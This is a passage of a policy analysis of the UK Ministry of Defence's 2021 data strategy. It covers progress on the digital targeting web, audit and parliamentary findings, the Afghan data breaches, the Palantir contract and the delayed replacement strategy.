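The MOD was slow to buy anything for the digital targeting web. In December 2025 Pollard, in *Military Intelligence* (2025), told an MP that the MOD had signed no contracts for the web's capabilities or equipment since mid-June, only some short-term ones for help with planning. A month later, in *Military Intelligence* (2026), he outlined the first version as the "digitisation of selected targeting processes", which is much less than a network joining every sensor to every weapon. In March the MOD was still collecting problems for industry to solve, and published them in its *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026). In April an MP asked which month the first version would arrive, and Pollard, in *Navy* (2026), repeated that it would come in 2026.

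As of early December, the MOD does not appear to have announced that the first version was finished. The clearest results come from the Army's Project Asgard, which links drones, armoured vehicles and other weapons so that soldiers can find and hit targets faster. British forces in Estonia already use it. Janes, the defence publisher, reports that the Army used the targeting web as part of Asgard during Exercise Arrcade Strike in May 2026, which involved hundreds of soldiers. *ARX robot first to plug into British Army's ASGARD network* (West, 2026) reports that a ground robot made by ARX Robotics sent targets into the Asgard network in Kenya in November. ARX says this made finding, deciding on and striking a target ten times faster, but the company has an interest in the result.

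Asgard shows that the Army can connect systems it has chosen for the purpose, but not that the Navy and RAF can join in or that old systems can supply usable data. The final deadline is also unclear. In January Pollard refused to give a date for "full" implementation because the web would have to keep evolving, but in June the MOD scheduled the web's "full operating capability" for 2030 to 2035. It is reasonable for software to keep changing, but progress would be easier to judge if the MOD said which systems it expected to connect each year.

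### Do newer models still need tidy data?

The MOD wrote its data strategy before general-purpose AI models were widely used, and it appears to have published little on whether they reduce the need for standardised data. They probably do for some work. A current model can read untidy reports, match columns with different names, write code to convert formats and suggest labels for a person to check. Such a model would now help the intelligence analyst scrolling through 500 gigabytes of captured material more than a new data standard would. This weakens the case for cleaning up old records by hand before anyone tries to use them.

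Targeting still needs standards, because a fixed format is quicker and safer than having a model interpret each message. A model also cannot reliably recover information that nobody recorded, such as a unit of measurement.

The other barriers are mostly about permission. A contractor with no duty to hand over data can withhold it, however good the model is. Secret data needs a model running on a system cleared for Secret, and in June 2026 the MOD was still promising a first version of its defence-wide Secret cloud for later that year. Giving a model access to everything would also increase the risk that comes from combining files. A model can flag that two databases show different numbers of vehicles fit for use, but someone responsible for the data has to find out which is right.

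## Did the MOD meet the strategy's aims for 2025?

The MOD missed at least one of the strategy's four outcomes by its own timetable. Its test for a skilled workforce was that the right sensors, decision-makers and effectors would connect, but even a basic version of the digital targeting web that would connect them was not due until 2026. Judging the other three outcomes requires figures that the MOD does not appear to have published. The assessment that the House of Commons Defence Committee wanted by July 2025 does not seem to have been published either.

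### The measures and the timeline

The Ministry of Defence listed 14 provisional measures of success in the strategy. The table compares seven of them with the public record.

| Example measure | What appears to be public by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 60% more qualified data staff | No starting figure and no result |
| An owner and a steward for every data domain (area of data) | No count of domains, owners or stewards |
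| A data catalogue in full use in every organisation | An early version, built with the Navy and DE&S by April 2022 |
| A rise of two levels on a five-level maturity scale | No scores from before or after |
| A local data leader and team in every organisation by 2025 | Examples, such as DE&S, but no full list |
| Data-literacy training completed by all personnel | No completion rate |
| Data sovereignty addressed in all new contracts, with the balance of benefit in the MOD's favour | No figures |

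Some of these targets would have been poor even with good figures to measure them. An organisation already at level four of five cannot meet a target of rising two levels. The MOD also wanted a 70% increase in customer satisfaction with self-service data tools, which is impossible if more than about 59% of users are already satisfied. Naming an owner for every domain is easy to count, but the owner may do nothing. The catalogue is a better measure because users can search it and see what is missing.

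The MOD could have fixed the targets by defining benchmarks and tracking progress against them, as it promised to do. But it needed to start early, because a maturity score from 2025 shows little about progress without one from 2021. If the MOD took baseline scores, it did not publish them.

The strategy's delivery plan is a one-page chart of milestones from 2021 to 2025. The Ministry of Defence planned for the Defence Data Office, the Data Estate Map and its capability for exploiting data each to go from initial to full operation. TLBs and programmes would fully adopt the data controls, and the workforce would be "transformed", with the right mix of data skills. The MOD could settle whether the map is in full operation with a short announcement, but it is hard to think what would prove that a workforce has been transformed.

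### What the auditors found in 2022

The best outside evidence is the National Audit Office's October 2022 review of the wider Digital Strategy. The auditors interviewed all 16 chief information officers in the TLBs and other defence organisations, and examined business cases, board minutes, risk assessments and performance dashboards. They generally considered performance only up to 30 June 2022, nine months after the data strategy came out.

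The auditors liked the strategy as written and found that the MOD had substantially improved the governance of its digital work. All 16 officers were aligned with the strategy, trying to be, or supportive of it. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the MOD's central chief information officer set half of the appraisal objectives for his counterparts in the TLBs. Still, the officers were willing to criticise Defence Digital. They told the auditors that its poor record on projects gave TLBs a reason to keep or build their own systems instead of relying on shared ones, which leads to data silos.

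The auditors also drew on the MOD's internal reviews, which were more critical. One review, in early 2022, found that some technology teams inside Defence Digital had not adopted the common data and technology standards, either because they were under pressure to deliver or because they wanted to innovate. This is the most worrying finding for the data rules, because if teams in the organisation that wrote the standards did not follow them, a busy Army project team was unlikely to do better. The Data Office was still planning its programme for testing compliance.

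Another internal review, an audit in March 2022, found that the MOD had no central strategy for its legacy systems and had not fully mapped them. The MOD would have struggled to list all its data without knowing which systems held it.

Defence Digital set tasks for the TLBs and asked them to report progress. For 2022-23 it gave nine of them 32 tasks each, including 12 on cyber defence and four on data exploitation, which included work with the Foundry and the Defence AI Centre. By the end of June, three months into the year, the TLBs themselves rated 66% of all their tasks as on track or having only minor issues, and said 29% had moderate issues or might not be completed.

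The MOD had separate plans for each workstream of the Digital Strategy but had not combined them into a complete delivery plan, so it could not readily show whether it was on track. The chief information officer also had limited power to speed up work outside Defence Digital, because he did not directly control the TLBs' share of the digital budget. The auditors described the 2025 deadline as "ambitious".

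### What the MOD told Parliament

In February 2023 the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines public spending, was blunter. Its chair, Meg Hillier, said the MOD was "frankly not up to the task it faces". In *Time for MoD to fundamentally change the way it operates, says PAC* (2023), the announcement of its report, the committee complained that the MOD still had no delivery plan that would let it work at the necessary pace and scale. The committee wanted a realistic, costed programme, and the MOD's plan was now due in April.

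The second permanent secretary, Paul Lincoln (2023), replied on 31 August in *Letter to Meg Hillier MP, Chair of the Public Accounts Committee*. He wrote that the MOD was now reporting progress against a plan and using metrics to track it. Some results were good. Defence Digital had achieved 93% of its significant customer milestones in 2022-23, up from 78% the year before, and user satisfaction had risen from 86% to 93%. Fifteen applications used the MOD's digital identity service, against a target of 50 by 2025. One major programme had improved from red to amber, but another, MODNet Evolve, which was replacing the core IT contracts, was still red.

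None of this answers the questions in the data strategy. Lincoln reported under the heading of data exploitation that the Foundry was operating and that the Defence AI Centre had reached full operating capability. He gave no figures for data specialists, data owners and stewards, the data catalogue or data maturity. The letter's only maturity score, 1.9 against a target of 3, was for cyber defence.

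The committee had asked about the digital strategy as a whole, so Lincoln was not dodging a question about data. But the MOD published a current level and a target for cyber, and its failure to do the same for data suggests that it either had no agreed measures two years into the strategy or did not want to share them.

Lincoln was also vague about skills. By June 2022 Defence Digital had hired only 42 of the 151 people it wanted with critical technical skills. The committee asked the MOD how it had changed recruitment and what measurable effect the changes had had. Lincoln described new campaigns and said the Treasury had approved better pay for digital specialists, but he didn't say how many people the MOD had hired as a result.

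### Security: the Afghan data breaches

The Afghan Relocations and Assistance Policy (ARAP) offers relocation and other help to Afghans who worked for British forces. A leaked list of applicants could help the Taliban find them. In September 2021, the month the MOD published its data strategy, the ARAP team was still sharing data by email. Pollard (2025, *Afghanistan*) told Parliament that in several incidents in 2021, staff put applicants' addresses in the "to" field of a group email, which let recipients identify each other.

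After the September breach, the Foundry's automation team and the Data Office built a secure platform for the ARAP team in six weeks. The MOD told the National Audit Office that all ARAP caseworkers could now process cases on it and that the team was using it to track and help more than 10,000 people. This is one of the better examples of the data strategy's benefits, because reusing common architectures and systems let the developers work quickly.

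A much worse breach followed in February 2022. *'Serious departmental error'* (Markson, 2025) reported that an official sent a file with data on 18,714 applicants outside authorised government systems. The public learned of it only in July 2025, when a judge lifted a super-injunction, a court order that had banned reporting of both the breach and the order itself.

Official accounts of the cause differ. Beyond the Vote, a site that tracks parliamentary papers, summarises the MOD's account in *Letter from the Permanent Secretary of the Ministry of Defence* (2025). David Williams, then its permanent secretary, called the breach "a one-off action" and not a sign of a wider culture of non-compliance, but conceded that the lack of appropriate systems had made it easier. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, also concluded that systemic non-compliance was not the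 cause.

The Public Accounts Committee counted 49 breaches at the Afghan applications unit between 2021 and August 2025, seven of them serious enough to report to the regulator. It was more critical of the MOD, concluding that the ministry had not put sufficient preventive controls in place after the breaches of autumn 2021, according to Beyond the Vote (2025).

The committee has the better argument, because the secure rule is partly meant to limit the damage one person can do. The official's mistake may well have been a one-off, but a file on 18,714 people that somebody could attach to an email was a constant risk, and the MOD had received a warning five months earlier.

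Williams dated the MOD's new casework system to May 2022, which is also hard to reconcile with the six-week platform. If the Foundry began work straight after the September breach, the team should have had a secure platform by about November, well before the file leaked. The National Audit Office did not date the build, so it may have started later. Or the platform may have been ready while staff kept working from old files. Those files would have stayed exposed until someone moved the data to the platform and found and deleted the old copies.

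*The Afghanistan Response Route* (National Audit Office, 2025) gives the MOD's estimate of around £850 million to resettle 7,355 people in the UK through a scheme set up for those affected. This is more than half of the Digital Strategy's extra £1.6 billion.

The final figure could be higher, because the estimate leaves out legal costs and compensation. The National Audit Office also said in *MoD does not know exact cost to date of Afghan data breach* that it had not seen enough evidence to be confident in the estimate. It later found a £2.56 billion shortfall in the provisions for liabilities in the MOD's 2023-24 accounts, according to its *Spending watchdog issues qualified opinions on Ministry of Defence accounts*. That sum also covers the main ARAP scheme and unrelated injury claims, so it does not measure the cost of the breach.

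The breach happened in February 2022, only five months after the data strategy was published, so it is better evidence of how poorly the MOD handled data beforehand than of whether the rules worked. The 49 incidents are a fairer test because they run to 2025, but the total does not show whether breaches became rarer. There are signs of improvement. The new casework system has audit logs and stricter access controls, and in early 2025 government internal auditors found "good progress" on the recommendations of a review of the MOD's data protection.

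### Sovereignty: the Palantir contract

In December 2025 the MOD awarded Palantir a £240 million contract without competition, and MPs debated it in the Commons on 10 February 2026. Palantir's nationality does not by itself break the strategy's sovereign rule, but it is harder to judge whether the MOD could afford to stop using the company.

The MOD can own its records and still depend on the supplier of its analytics platform. The platform also contains the software that cleans and joins the records, the permissions that determine who sees what, and the dashboards that staff have learned to use. If the MOD can take only its records when it leaves, it will have to rebuild the rest.

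In January 2026, an MP asked in a written question how the MOD assesses the need to rebuild its data analytics architecture, get fresh security accreditation and retrain staff. Pollard (2026), in *Ministry of Defence*, replied that the MOD keeps all three areas under continual review, and that a decision to rebuild depends on whether current systems still fit its data principles and architectural standards. This is a reasonable way to decide whether a system is good enough to keep, but it does not show how much replacing the system would cost, which can rise each year even if the system meets every standard.

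There are practical reasons to stay with a supplier whose software already works. A competition takes time, a new platform needs accreditation before it can hold secret data, and the forces need tools now. But the same reasons will apply even more strongly when the next contract is due, because more staff and systems will depend on the software by then. A direct award also gives up the bargaining power that comes from competition.

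The strategy says new contracts should address data sovereignty with the balance of benefit in the MOD's favour, which is a good test. To pass it, the MOD would need the right to export its data, and the logic built on it, in a documented format and at a known price. A clause stating that the MOD owns its data would not be enough. Ideally, the MOD would also practise moving the data and logic before it had to. Ministers could address much of the worry about dependence by publishing these contract terms.

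### The replacement strategy

The MOD decided to replace the data strategy as its 2025 deadline approached. At a conference in London on 3 December 2025, Brigadier Jamie Balfour, the MOD's head of digital strategy, said that the 2021 document still had "richness within details, but it must be updated". Rozouvan reported in *UK MoD overhauling digital strategy amid concerns over 'exceptionally vulnerable' networks* that a combined Digital and Data Strategy for Defence was due before the third quarter of 2026. That meant by the end of June, or by the end of September if the MOD was counting in financial years.

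Both dates have passed, and the new strategy does not appear to have come out. In August 2026 the Ministry of Defence still had the 2021 document on its data strategy web page. That month it announced Dan Rodenhurst's appointment as digital chief. The announcement described his job as delivering the digital, data and AI ambitions of the Defence Investment Plan, and did not mention a new strategy. The ministry's *Future Combat Air System Digital Strategy* (2026), published in July, covers only the next generation of combat aircraft.

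The reorganisation of the department may explain some of the delay. Defence Digital's *Building on the progress of the past year and moving forward* (2026), a post on the MOD's technology blog, acknowledged that Defence Reform and the Strategic Defence Review had "rightly taken focus" in 2025. The change of leadership probably added to the delay. According to *UK defence ministry in crisis hunt for digital leader* (2026), an article from March, the new chief's job was to include creating a single digital strategy. Rodenhurst was not due to start until September.

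Little is known about what the new version will change. It will combine digital and data policy in one document, and Balfour said it would respond to new threats and emerging technologies. He described the forces' data, and the network that carries it, as "exceptionally vulnerable", so the new strategy will probably cover security in more detail. In the remarks Rozouvan reported, Balfour did not say whether the MOD had met the old aims. If the new strategy includes another target for data specialists, the MOD should first publish how many it has now.
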